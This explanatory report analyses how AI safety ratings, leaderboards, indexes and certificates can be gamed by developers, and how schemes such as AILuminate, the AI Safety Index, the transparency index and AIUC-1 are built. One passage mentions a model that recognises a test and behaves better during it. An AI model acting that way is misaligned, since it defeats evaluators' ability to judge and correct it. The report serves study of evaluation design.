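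An auditor also shouldn't always divide its resources in proportion to the size of each harm. In another of their examples, two harms are equally large but one is easier to measure. Moving some of the privacy budget to the harder one reduces the gap, because extra precision adds little to the measurement of the easier one, which is already clear.

In simulated audits, plans found by computer search reduced the gap more than plans that spread attention evenly. The improvement was 5–14% when all harms mattered equally and 20–44% when they did not, except under the tightest privacy budget, where the two kinds of plan performed about equally well. These experiments are entirely synthetic and assume that the developer knows the plan, responds perfectly and hides nothing.

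### What leaderboards reward

A leaderboard is also a rating rule, because its published method determines which tasks count and how results on them are combined into a rank. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen model developers that divide investment among capabilities such as coding and maths in order to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible.

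If all developers are equally good at turning investment into each capability, there is an equilibrium in which they all build the same model. Larger differences in productivity can lead to specialisation. In one example, each of two developers is four times as productive in one capability as in the other, and each invests only in its strong one. But in another example, developers with very different strengths end up with almost the same mix of capabilities.

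The paper compares these ideas with ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. The ratings come from Arena, formerly LM Arena, a site where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Performance converged between July 2024 and September 2026, as the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53% and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. Developers also improved more where they were further behind, by about 4.8 points more at the next release for each extra 10 points of distance from the best rival.

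Developers' mixes of strengths have not converged in the same way. After adjusting for overall performance, the paper finds that their profiles are about as similar as they would be by chance. Google's and Meta's models, for example, do relatively well in creative writing and relatively badly in coding and maths. These differences grew at first but have since shrunk. The paper acknowledges that the data do not show that leaderboards caused any of this, because competition and model development change together.

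For safety, the choice of categories may matter more than whether models converge. The analysis uses eight categories, including coding, maths, creative writing and following instructions, and none concerns safety. A developer that moves staff from safety to coding can therefore climb such a leaderboard, and its rank will not reflect the reduced work on safety.

### Entering the same model several times

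A developer can also rise on a leaderboard without improving its model. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies developers that enter several copies of the same model. Each copy gets its own set of votes, so its score depends partly on luck, and entering more copies raises the chance that one of them scores well.

Suppose ten developers each enter one model and all the models are equally good. Each developer has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters ten copies of its model, it has 10 of the 19 entries and its chance rises to 53%.

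Hays and colleagues prove more generally that a developer benefits from entering another copy of a model if the model has a real but uncertain chance of topping a ranking the developer cares about, and if there are enough models and enough votes on each pair. This holds even if voters behave exactly as the leaderboard's statistical method assumes.

They also simulated votes, treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality. For some models, adding a single copy improved the best rank by about eight places on average. The largest gains came in specialised rankings such as coding, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes and many models had similar scores. The very best and very worst models gained almost nothing. The simulations show only what copying could achieve, and all the copies in them are public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues,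 2025) concerns a different practice, in which developers test several variants privately and release the best.

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank, in which each developer ranks its own models. If a model outscores one that its developer ranked higher, the leaderboard lowers its score to match. Suppose two identical copies of a model score 1,500 and 1,520 by luck. The second copy keeps its 1,520 only if the developer ranked it first; otherwise its score is cut to 1,500. Because the developer has to rank the copies without knowing which will score higher, the extra copy gives it no advantage. In the simulations, developers gained almost nothing from submitting copies under this rule.

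A developer can undermine the remedy by misreporting which of its models is better. If it mainly wants to win the ranking for open-weight models (those anyone can download), it might rank its open model above a slightly better closed one, so that bad luck for the closed model can't lower the open one's standing. On a live leaderboard, it could also enter copies of a model one at a time and rank each new copy above the last until one scored well by luck.

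### How few tasks it takes to reach first place

When a benchmark's questions are fixed, a developer can also train a model on them. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculate how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to include in training for its model to come first. They did this for 22 models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table gives this number for the median model.

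| How the leaderboard combines results | MMLU (of 57) | BIG-Bench Hard (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tasks won against each rival | 29 | 12 |
| Average win rate against rivals | 44.5 | 22 |

The median model on MMLU needs to be trained on little more than a quarter of the subjects under the common method of averaging scores, but on more than three quarters under the average win rate. A few very large gains can raise an average score a lot, whereas a win on a task counts the same towards the win rate whatever its margin.

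The calculation favours the developer because it assumes that training on a task brings a perfect score, does not lower scores on other tasks and provokes no response from rivals. Real developers would generally need to train on more tasks, but models already near the top may need very few. When models are ranked by average score, 14% of the MMLU models could reach first place by training on five subjects or fewer, though this figure is very uncertain because there are only 22 models. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share is about 1%.

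Both benchmarks measure capability, but safety ratings also combine test results. The Artificial Analysis safety index combines only five sets of tests, so a developer would have fewer to target.

Ranking models by win rate instead of average score best resists training on the test, but developers can manipulate it by entering extra models, because a model's win rate depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks out of five, so A comes first. B's developer then enters C, which scores just below B on every task. A beats both of the others on three tasks and neither on the other two, for six wins. B beats C on all five tasks and A on two, for seven wins. B is now first, although neither A nor B has changed. With average scores, adding C would not change the order of A and B.

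### Announced, secret and random tests

Raters can stop publishing test questions to keep developers from training on them, but *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) finds that secrecy isn't always best. The paper compares testing to catching speeding drivers. When learning takes a lot of effort, students may give up unless they know exactly what the test requires.

Suppose an AI system can fail in 100 ways and the rater can check only 10 of them. Each failure the rater finds costs the developer 10 in lost sales. Fixing each kind of failure costs an able developer 0.5 and a weak one 3.

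If the rater announces which 10 of the 100 failures it will check, both developers fix those 10 and ignore the other 90. If it picks the 10 at random and keeps them secret, each failure has a one in ten chance of being checked, and leaving it unfixed carries an average penalty of 1. The able developer then fixes all 100, while the weak one fixes none.

The rater can do better by combining the announced and secret tests. It could announce 5 kinds of failure and choose another 5 at random from the remaining 95. The average penalty for an unannounced failure is then 0.53, which is still just enough to make the able developer fix everything. The weak developer fixes only the 5 announced kinds. If half of all developers are able, the average developer fixes 10 kinds of failure under the announced test, 50 under the secret test and 52.5 under the combined test.

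An AI rater can keep the questions secret, the topics secret, or both. Many raters hide only the questions, as the AILuminate safety benchmark does with its prompts, but developers can still shift effort towards the topics on the test. In Burnat and Davidson's analysis, the developer never sees a test question but still neglects the harms the auditor monitors least. To prevent this, the rater has to make the topics unpredictable too.

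If the rater tests a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can record the secret questions, so the rater needs a steady supply of new ones.

Choosing questions at random from a large public pool makes it easier for outsiders to check that the rater chose them fairly. Developers can train on the pool, but if it covers the subject thoroughly, doing so may really improve the model. The main drawback is that chance affects the result. Suppose a model answers 76% of the pool safely and the pass mark is 80%. With 100 random questions, it passes about one time in five, which gives the developer a reason to keep asking for another test. With 1,000 questions, it almost never passes.

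### Giving less weight to measures that are easy to game

A rater can also use measures that are easy to game but give them less weight. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that a rater may learn more by committing to a rule that responds less to such data than the data would seem to justify.

In a small example in the spirit of their model, a rater tries to predict how safe each system is. True safety varies among developers with a variance of 1. Each developer can also inflate its measured score by an amount equal to the weight, w, that the rating gives the measure, multiplied by the developer's gaming ability, which is unrelated to safety and has a variance of 2. If every developer inflated its score equally, the rater could subtract the inflation, so the problem comes from differences in inflation between developers.

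The rater's mean squared error is then (1 − w)² + 2w⁴. If the rater ignores the measure (w = 0), the error is 1. If it takes the measure at face value (w = 1), the error is 2, which is worse than ignoring the measure. The error is lowest at w = 0.5, where it is 0.375.

Once the scores are in, though, even a rater with no wish to please anyone has a reason to abandon its rule of weighting them at 0.5. The low weight has discouraged gaming, so the scores are more reliable than that weight implies, and the best prediction would give them a weight of 0.67. Developers who expect the rater to raise the weight will game more. If the rater always uses whatever weight looks best afterwards, the weight settles at 0.59 and the error rises to 0.41.

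Ball (2025), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, extends the analysis to ratings that combine several measures into one score. To discourage distortion, the best score gives some measures less weight than they would otherwise get, and it gives others more so that the score is still right on average. A user who sees only this score can't reweight the measures, so in Ball's model the user is better off with the score than with all the underlying data. This is a reason for a rater not to publish everything it finds.

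Giving a low weight to a measure that is easy to game loses some information, and the rater has to know roughly how easily developers can game each measure. The low weight would also discourage real improvement on that measure, but this doesn't matter in these models because they take quality as given.

### Tests designed with cheating in mind

A rater can also design its test on the assumption that developers will cheat. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, start from the example of carmakers that fitted "defeat devices", which lowered emissions only during official tests. The closest AI equivalent would be a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it.

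In their model, a user wants to approve only products that meet a standard, and the maker can pay to fake a better test result. The best test usually has an official pass mark higher than the user's standard, yet some products that fall short of that standard still pass.

In one of the paper's examples, the required level of safety is 0 and systems are spread evenly from −3 to 2. Approval gives the developer a payoff of 1. Faking a result that is d better than the truth reduces the developer's payoff by γd/(1 + d), so a higher γ makes faking less worthwhile.

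When γ is 2, the rater should set the pass mark at 1. The developer of a system just below 0 would have to spend slightly more than 1 to fake a pass, so it doesn't try. Systems between 0 and 1 are safe enough but would fail an honest test, so their developers fake the difference. As a result, every system that is safe enough passes, and no others do. But developers of systems between 0 and 1 spend an average of 61% of the value of approval on faking, which doesn't make their systems any safer.

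When γ is 1.3, even a pass mark of 2, the highest possible level, doesn't deter everyone from faking. The developer of a system at −0.5 could fake a 2 for 0.93 and gain 0.07. The rater can remove this temptation by passing the system 7% of the time without any faking. Unsafe systems then have at most about a 13% chance of passing, and every safe one passes. When γ is 1, faking is so easy that the rater also has to fail a fifth of the safe systems to avoid tempting the developers of very unsafe ones to fake.

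A real rater would struggle to defend a rule that sometimes passes systems the rater has measured as unsafe, and would face pressure to drop the rule after the first accident. The model also takes each system's true safety as given. If developers can invest in safety, the chance that an unsafe system will pass gives them less reason to do so.

Detecting falsification can improve a test, because a user who sees signs of cheating can trust a good result less. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that detection helps most when faking takes little effort or money. When faking takes neither, no test can give the user useful information without detection.

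## How public safety grades and indexes for AI are built

The rating rules in the models above are simple enough to fit on one line, but real raters have to turn thousands of test answers, or hundreds of pages of company documents, into a grade. Four public schemes do this in different ways. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index and AILuminate, which comes from the industry consortium MLCommons, both compute a score from AI models' answers to test prompts. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by a research centre at Stanford University, counts how many of 100 kinds of information a company discloses.

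| Scheme | Rates | Basis of the result | Form of the result | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Chat models, with or without safety filters | Share of violating answers, compared with a reference system | One of five grades | Version 1.0 |
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Models | Weighted mean of refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones | Exact score | December 2026 |
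| AI Safety Index | Companies | Average of experts' grades | Score and letter grade | Summer 2026 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Companies | Number of indicators met | Score out of 100 | December 2025 |

### Grades computed from test answers

AILuminate measures how a chat model responds to a fairly unsophisticated user with harmful intentions. As MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains, testers send the model a set of prompts and record its responses. A group of specialised AI models then flags the responses that violate a published standard. The percentage of responses flagged determines the model's overall grade and its grade for each of 12 hazards, which range from violent crime to medical advice without a disclaimer.

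Developers can read MLCommons' standard and grade formula in advance and practise on 12,000 public prompts per language. MLCommons keeps another 12,000 private for the official test. Each test consists of a single message and the model's answer, so the benchmark misses attacks that take several messages. MLCommons warns that a good grade means only that the test found no critical weakness.

The top grade, "Excellent", also requires very accurate judging models, because violations must occur in fewer than 0.1% of responses, or fewer than 12 in 12,000. If the judging models wrongly flagged one harmless response in every thousand, a perfectly safe system would be at that limit.

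A developer can keep its model out of MLCommons' results by prohibiting benchmarking or by asking MLCommons to omit it. MLCommons then lists the model as an opt-out. One results page lists opt-outs from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA. Few developers would opt out if buyers assumed the worst about ungraded models, as users do in Xiao's theoretical model.

Artificial Analysis needs less cooperation, because it tests proprietary models through their developers' interfaces and runs open-weight models itself. Four of the five components of its index are public evaluations, and the company developed the fifth to test whether common tricks can get round a model's refusals. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends on judgement or context. The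 company plans to add more nuanced harms and more sophisticated attacks later.

The weight an index gives to refusing harmful requests can decide which of two models ranks higher. Suppose a cautious model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while a more helpful model refuses 85% and answers 99%. With equal weights, the helpful model scores higher, 92 to 87.5. If refusals count twice as much, the cautious model scores higher, 90 to 89.7.

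Companies that make models helped decide what the index covers. It uses a list of business risks by NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both publish their own models. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) presented the two companies' shared approach to these risks in October. NVIDIA has since combined the list with tests and training methods in a toolkit called Model Risk Bench, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). A developer can therefore train its model against the same list of risks the index uses, which might make the model safer or only better at this kind of test.

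This kind of industry involvement is common. MLCommons counts AI developers among its members. Gray Swan launched its own tracker of model risks on the same day as the Artificial Analysis index. It developed 12 of its 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA and also tests models privately for AI companies. Gray Swan (2026) states that it keeps its public evaluations separate from this private work by funding them itself, retaining editorial control and publishing a conflict-of-interest policy.

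### A grade that depends on other systems

AILuminate sets most of its grades relative to a reference system's violation rate, so the number of violations that earns each of those grades can change. The reference system combines the two best performers among the open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that MLCommons tested. The table uses illustrative percentages to show what each grade requires if 2% of the reference system's responses are violations, and if a safer reference system lowers this to 1%.

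| Grade | Rule | Reference at 2% | Reference at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% | 1.5% to 3% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% | Above 3% |

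Under MLCommons's formula, a system with 1.8% violations gets a "Good" when the reference is at 2%. When the reference improves to 1%, the same system gets a "Fair" because the standard for a "Good" is now stricter, even though neither the formula nor the system has changed.

Building a scale this way is sensible because nearly all models would eventually meet a fixed limit as they get safer, and the grade would then no longer help buyers choose. The limit for "Excellent" does not change, so developers also have one constant target to work toward.

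The drawback is that a developer can know the formula and still not know how safe its next model has to be. To be sure of a "Good" whether the reference is at 2% or 1%, it has to get violations down to 1.5%. Some developers will build in that margin. Others may find it too expensive and settle for a "Fair", much as the weakest developers in the earlier example gave up because the test was inaccurate. A buyer who sees a "Good" one year and a "Fair" the next also can't tell whether the system got worse without the underlying percentages.

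The choice of reference also gives a few companies an incentive not to make their small open models safer. If a company's small model is part of the reference, making it safer makes it harder for the company's larger model to earn a good grade. The effect is probably weak, since a rival's small model can replace it in the reference.

The required level moves when MLCommons recalculates the reference. In June 2026 the safety benchmark was still at version 1.0. MLCommons had also released a draft benchmark, version 0.5, for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards. The draft benchmark compares a model's safety under attack with its safety when it isn't being attacked. MLCommons doesn't name the models in the draft results, so the results can't yet affect any developer's sales.

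### Grades from a panel of experts

In summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rated nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (companies' published policies on handling dangerous capabilities), existential safety, governance and information sharing. It chose them partly by their position on the Arena leaderboard, though it kept DeepSeek for one more edition after the company had dropped out of the top ten. The institute asks its reviewers to apply absolute standards, so one company's improvement shouldn't lower another's grade.

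The institute collected public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June 2026, and emailed each company a 35-question survey. Seven experts from universities and non-profits then read the evidence and gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew best. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area scores to get each company's overall score.

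Each area counts for a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it contains, but the reviewers decide how much each indicator matters within its area. If they weighted indicators equally within each area, each of the four indicators on existential safety would count for about 4% of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing for less than 2%.

One of the ten information-sharing indicators records whether a company completed the institute's own survey. Another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably object to losing marks for disagreeing with its rater's campaign, but these two indicators carry too little weight to explain the large gaps between companies.

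A panel can judge things that no test prompt measures, such as who in a company has the power to stop a launch. It can also account for differences between legal systems. Chinese companies publish fewer voluntary policies, perhaps partly because they deal with regulators in other ways, so the institute gives reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules.

But outsiders can't reproduce the grades, because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. The reviewers also depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims or assess, for example, what they spend protecting their models from theft. Companies can answer the survey and the institute invites corrections, but its description of the method doesn't mention a stage where companies can contest draft grades.

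The table gives the overall scores from the institute's reports on its last three editions, and whether each company answered the last two surveys.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered survey, winter 2025 | Answered survey, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | Yes | Yes |
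| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | No | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | No | No |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | No | No |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | 0.33 (F) | Not rated | No |

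Some press accounts of the 2026 ranking don't match the report. For example, a news agency story on NDTV swapped the positions of two companies, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.

Letter grades can make small changes look important. The institute appears to round scores down, so a company needs at least 2.3 for a C+. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, and its grade on the scorecard fell from C+ to C, although it is still listed as a C+ in the text of the same report. If five reviewers grade an area and one gives a C instead of a B, the overall score falls by 0.03, the same amount as OpenAI's decline. Two reviewers had also left the panel since the previous edition, and one had joined.

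### Counting what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index leaves less to its judges' discretion. Each of its 100 indicators gives a company one point for disclosing a particular kind of information. The indicators cover how a company builds its model, how the model works and how people use it, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Because the points are for disclosure, a company could score well by describing poor safety practices in detail.

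The researchers publish the indicators, the scores and a report on each company's disclosures, so outsiders can check much of the work. For the first edition, in 2023, the researchers searched for the information themselves. For the second, in May 2024, they asked developers to submit it, which let companies make their own case.

Most of the scorers are academics, but one team member, Kevin Klyman, joined Google, a rated company, in October 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) discloses the move and states that the team had finalised all the scores before he joined and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

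Some of the same researchers have used public disclosures to check whether companies keep their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight pledges that the White House began obtaining from AI developers in 2023. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. On protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft, 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those 11 may protect their weights very well, because a company that publishes no evidence of its protections also scores zero.

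### What developers did between editions

The second edition of the transparency index provides the strongest sign that such an index can change what companies do. Eight developers had also been in the first edition seven months earlier, and all eight improved, by 19 points on average. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one. Both editions used the same 100 indicators, so easier questions can't explain the rise.

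Some of the increase in scores may reflect the new procedure, since developers could point out information that the researchers had missed in 2023. But the 14 developers in the second edition also disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of about 17 indicators each. They did so at the researchers' request, so coincidence is unlikely. However, the index had no comparison group of unrated companies, and disclosing a fact about a model usually takes much less work than making the model safer.

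The average score then fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers had added indicators, made several existing ones stricter and scored four companies for the first time. Two of these newcomers, xAI and Midjourney, scored 14 each, according to Stanford HAI's longer version of the university's article. The other 11 of the 13 companies averaged about 45, so these two account for roughly 5 of the 18 points lost. The rest could come from stricter indicators, other changes in the list of companies or less disclosure. Separating these causes would require scoring the same companies' 2024 disclosures against the 2025 indicators.

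Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much individual companies care about it, not on industry-wide incentives. If that is right, the index has not yet created much incentive for transparency.

Scores in the AI Safety Index also mix real and apparent change. In winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to complete its survey, and Meta did so for the next edition. Meta's score rose from 1.10 to 1.32, and its grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+. It also scored higher on risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Survey answers count as evidence in other areas too, so some of the rise may reflect better information about Meta rather than better practice.

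xAI did the opposite. It failed to submit the survey for the first time since the index began, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Its grades dropped for governance, information sharing, risk assessment and its safety framework.

The institute had meanwhile added two indicators under current harms, on major safety incidents and military use. These don't explain either company's change of rank very well. Meta rose overall even though its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-. xAI got an F in that area both times, and any decline within the F range could account for at most about 0.12 of the 0.52 points its overall score lost.

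Changes in reviewers' judgement may affect grades more than changes in the indicators. Six of the eight companies that appeared in both editions got a lower grade for risk assessment, although the six indicators in that area were the same. Reviewers may have become stricter, or tests that seemed adequate in 2025 may have looked weak for the more capable models of 2026. In either case, the lower grades would not mean that companies had done less testing. DeepSeek's overall score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47, while it still had no published safety framework. In winter 2025, when its score was highest, reviewers commended Chinese companies for practices that Chinese law requires.

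Some companies published policies after getting poor grades. The winter 2025 edition credited Meta and xAI with publishing safety frameworks. It also noted that Anthropic had promised to publish its whistleblowing policy, which Anthropic had done by the next edition. But new European and American rules on safety frameworks and reporting were approaching, and companies may have been preparing for those, so the timing alone can't show how much the index contributed.

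Companies have been slower to follow the more demanding advice. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai still had no published safety framework in summer 2026. The institute repeated its winter advice that OpenAI set measurable thresholds for acting on danger. It isn't surprising that companies filled in the survey first, since that is easier than writing a rule that might delay a product.

The clearest failure is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous levels, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios made this retreat the headline of its article, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One reviewer on the panel thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

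Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, and Meta's rose from D+ to C-. OpenAI's stayed the same, and only Google DeepMind's fell. The grades might have been higher without the weaker pledges. But each grade combines judgements about how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, so a longer, more detailed document can make up for a weaker promise. A developer that looked only at its grade could conclude that dropping the promise won't lower it, as long as the developer writes more about everything else.

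### Mistral's objection and open models

Mistral came last in its first appearance in the AI Safety Index. The French company, which makes open-weight models, told the news agency AFP that the index's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing them, NDTV reported. Max Tegmark, president of the institute behind the index, said the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" but never received an answer to its survey.

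Mistral's criticism of some of the indicators is reasonable. One measures whether a company prevents people from removing a model's safeguards by training it further. A company can control this for a model on its own servers but has little control over a model that anyone can download.

Other indicators apply equally to open and closed developers. Mistral could publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy and still release open models, but it got an F for both safety frameworks and governance. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also make open models, and both got a C- for current harms, the area that includes the indicator on removing safeguards. Mistral got an F in that area, partly because its models did badly on safety benchmarks.

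Raters that compute their grades must decide whether to test an open model alone or with the safety filters that a responsible business would add. Artificial Analysis tests open models without filters to imitate a determined attacker, who would leave them out. It tests proprietary models through the developer's own service, where the attacker can't switch off the developer's protections. This approach is realistic for deliberate misuse, but less useful to a bank that plans to run an open model behind its own filters. A lower score for the open model may partly reflect the missing filters.

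MLCommons grades bare models and complete systems separately, so buyers can look up the setup closest to their own. Mistral Large got a "Very Good" when combined with a filter on its output. This supports Mistral's complaint to the extent that buyers use its models with filters and the benchmarks behind the panel's grade tested the models without filters. The MLCommons grade doesn't refute the panel's much harsher verdict on the company in 2026, because Mistral Large dates from November 2024.

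## How AI certificates and statutory audits are built

Certifiers and auditors examine code, logs and internal documents that only the developer can provide, so unlike a public index, they can't grade a company that refuses to cooperate. The developer must either gain something by giving them access or be legally required to give it. The regimes in the table offer quite different rewards.

| Regime | Who fixes the criteria | What the developer gains | What a careless assessor can lose |
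|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 certificate | The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which updates them quarterly | Customers' trust and the option of insurance | Its accreditation from AIUC |
| Registered auditor in California | State law, plus industry standards where they exist | Evidence that it complies with state law | Its registration |
| IVO in California | The IVO proposes its methods and the state decides whether it qualifies | Possible help in a lawsuit | Its designation |
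| Notified body in the EU (a private assessor that a government designates) | EU law and European technical standards | Access to the EU market | Its designation, and possibly damages |

### AIUC-1 from scoping to renewal

AIUC-1 covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as answering customers or updating records. AIUC publishes the requirements, so a developer can read them before applying.

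A developer seeking AIUC-1 certification first decides which of its agents to submit. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop the standard, says that a company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest, meaning those that make the most decisions on their own, handle the most sensitive data or could do the most damage. But AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent" and lets the developer choose, so a company could certify a harmless help-desk agent and leave out the one that issues refunds. A buyer who hears only that the company "has AIUC-1" may assume that both passed.

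AIUC's staff then compare the developer's policies, documentation and safeguards with the requirements and help it close the gaps. An audit firm that the developer picks from AIUC's accredited list collects evidence and writes a report. BSI, one of these firms, examines governance, policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC runs the hostile prompts itself. If the results are good enough, AIUC issues the certificate and retests the agent every quarter. Most companies complete the initial process in four to eight weeks.

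The help with closing gaps may improve safety more than the verdict does, because it comes while the developer can still act on it. It also makes the pass rate hard to interpret. A developer that misses a requirement can fix the problem and continue, so nearly every developer that finishes might pass even if AIUC is strict. The share of applicants that had to change something, or that gave up, would be more informative.

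According to Sensiba, AIUC updates the standard every quarter to keep up with new capabilities, research and incidents. Frequent updates make it harder for developers to train an agent for one fixed test. They also make planning harder, because a developer that starts a year-long safety project can't know which requirements will apply when it finishes. Small additions probably do little harm, but large ones would resemble the rater that raises its threshold after the developer has spent the money.

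### One company in several roles

AIUC does most of the jobs that other certification schemes divide among several organisations.

| Job | Who does it for AIUC-1 |
|---|---|
| Writing the standard | AIUC, with outside contributors |
| Accrediting audit firms | AIUC |
| Choosing the agent and the audit firm | The developer |
| Reviewing controls and evidence | The audit firm |
| Attacking the agent with hostile prompts | AIUC |
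| Issuing the certificate | AIUC |
| Selling insurance to developers that want it | AIUC |

Under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, separate accreditation bodies check the firms that certify companies. BSI holds accreditation from three of these bodies. Schellman was the first firm that the American body ANAB accredited for ISO 42001, and also the first that AIUC authorised to audit against AIUC-1. Audit firms such as Schellman therefore answer to an outside accreditor for ISO 42001 and to AIUC for AIUC-1.

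The objection to this arrangement is that AIUC earns more when more companies hold its certificate, and no outside accreditor is in a position to object if it relaxes the requirements. An audit firm that called AIUC too lenient would be criticising the company that accredits it. The consortium of corporate security leaders behind the standard is a partial check, because their companies buy AI agents and would suffer if the certificate became worthless, but they don't decide individual cases. Schellman put the consortium at more than 60 people, and Sensiba later put it at more than 250.

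AIUC's founders reply that they would bear insured losses, so passing unsafe agents would cost them money. That cost outweighs the income from a certificate only if the insurance payout is large enough. Suppose AIUC earns $50,000 from a certificate, and passing a weak agent raises the chance of an insured claim by three percentage points. If the policy pays out $1 million, passing the agent costs AIUC $30,000 on average, less than it earns. If the policy pays out $5 million, the average cost is $150,000, and AIUC should refuse to certify the agent.

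But the insurance is optional. If only a quarter of certified developers buy the $5 million policy, the average cost of leniency falls to $37,500, and passing the weak agent is profitable again. The cost would be lower still if AIUC transferred part of the risk to other insurers.

An insurer can also protect itself by issuing the certificate but charging a higher premium when its tests show that an agent barely passes. The premium then reflects what AIUC knows about the agent, while the agent's buyers see only that it passed. In that case, buyers would learn more from a published premium than from the certificate.

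The founders' argument is stronger in the long run. AIUC will learn from claims which certified agents caused losses, and few raters get such direct evidence on whether their criteria work. But claims record only insured losses, so they may never include harm to strangers.

### How deeply an auditor looks

A pass also means little unless the user knows how thoroughly the assessor checked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how thorough an audit is, for companies whose AI is at most about a year behind the best. A thorough audit can find terrible safety practices, so a developer that advertises an "AAL-2 audit" has revealed nothing about how well it did.

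AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor still relies heavily on information from the company and draws conclusions mainly about a particular system's properties. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the whole company. These could include risks from models that the company uses internally and never releases.

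The auditor takes less on trust at AAL-3 and less still at AAL-4, where it can rule out that the company has deceived it about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either level, for technical and organisational reasons. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Higher levels require more access. Auditors may need to examine a model's internal workings, learn how the company trained it and allocates computing power, read records of decisions, and interview staff. Some of this information is too sensitive to send to an outside firm, so a few members of the audit team might read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

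The depth of an audit affects how much developers invest in safety. In the earlier example, safety work costs 4 and a pass is worth 10 as long as users trust it. Suppose a shallow audit catches only 30% of unsafe models. A developer that skips the work then passes 70% of the time and expects to earn 7, compared with 6 if it does the work, so it skips the work. If a deeper audit catches half of all unsafe models, skipping earns only 5 and the developer does the work. The auditor applies its rule honestly in both cases, but the shallow audit misses too many unsafe models to make safety work worthwhile for the developer.

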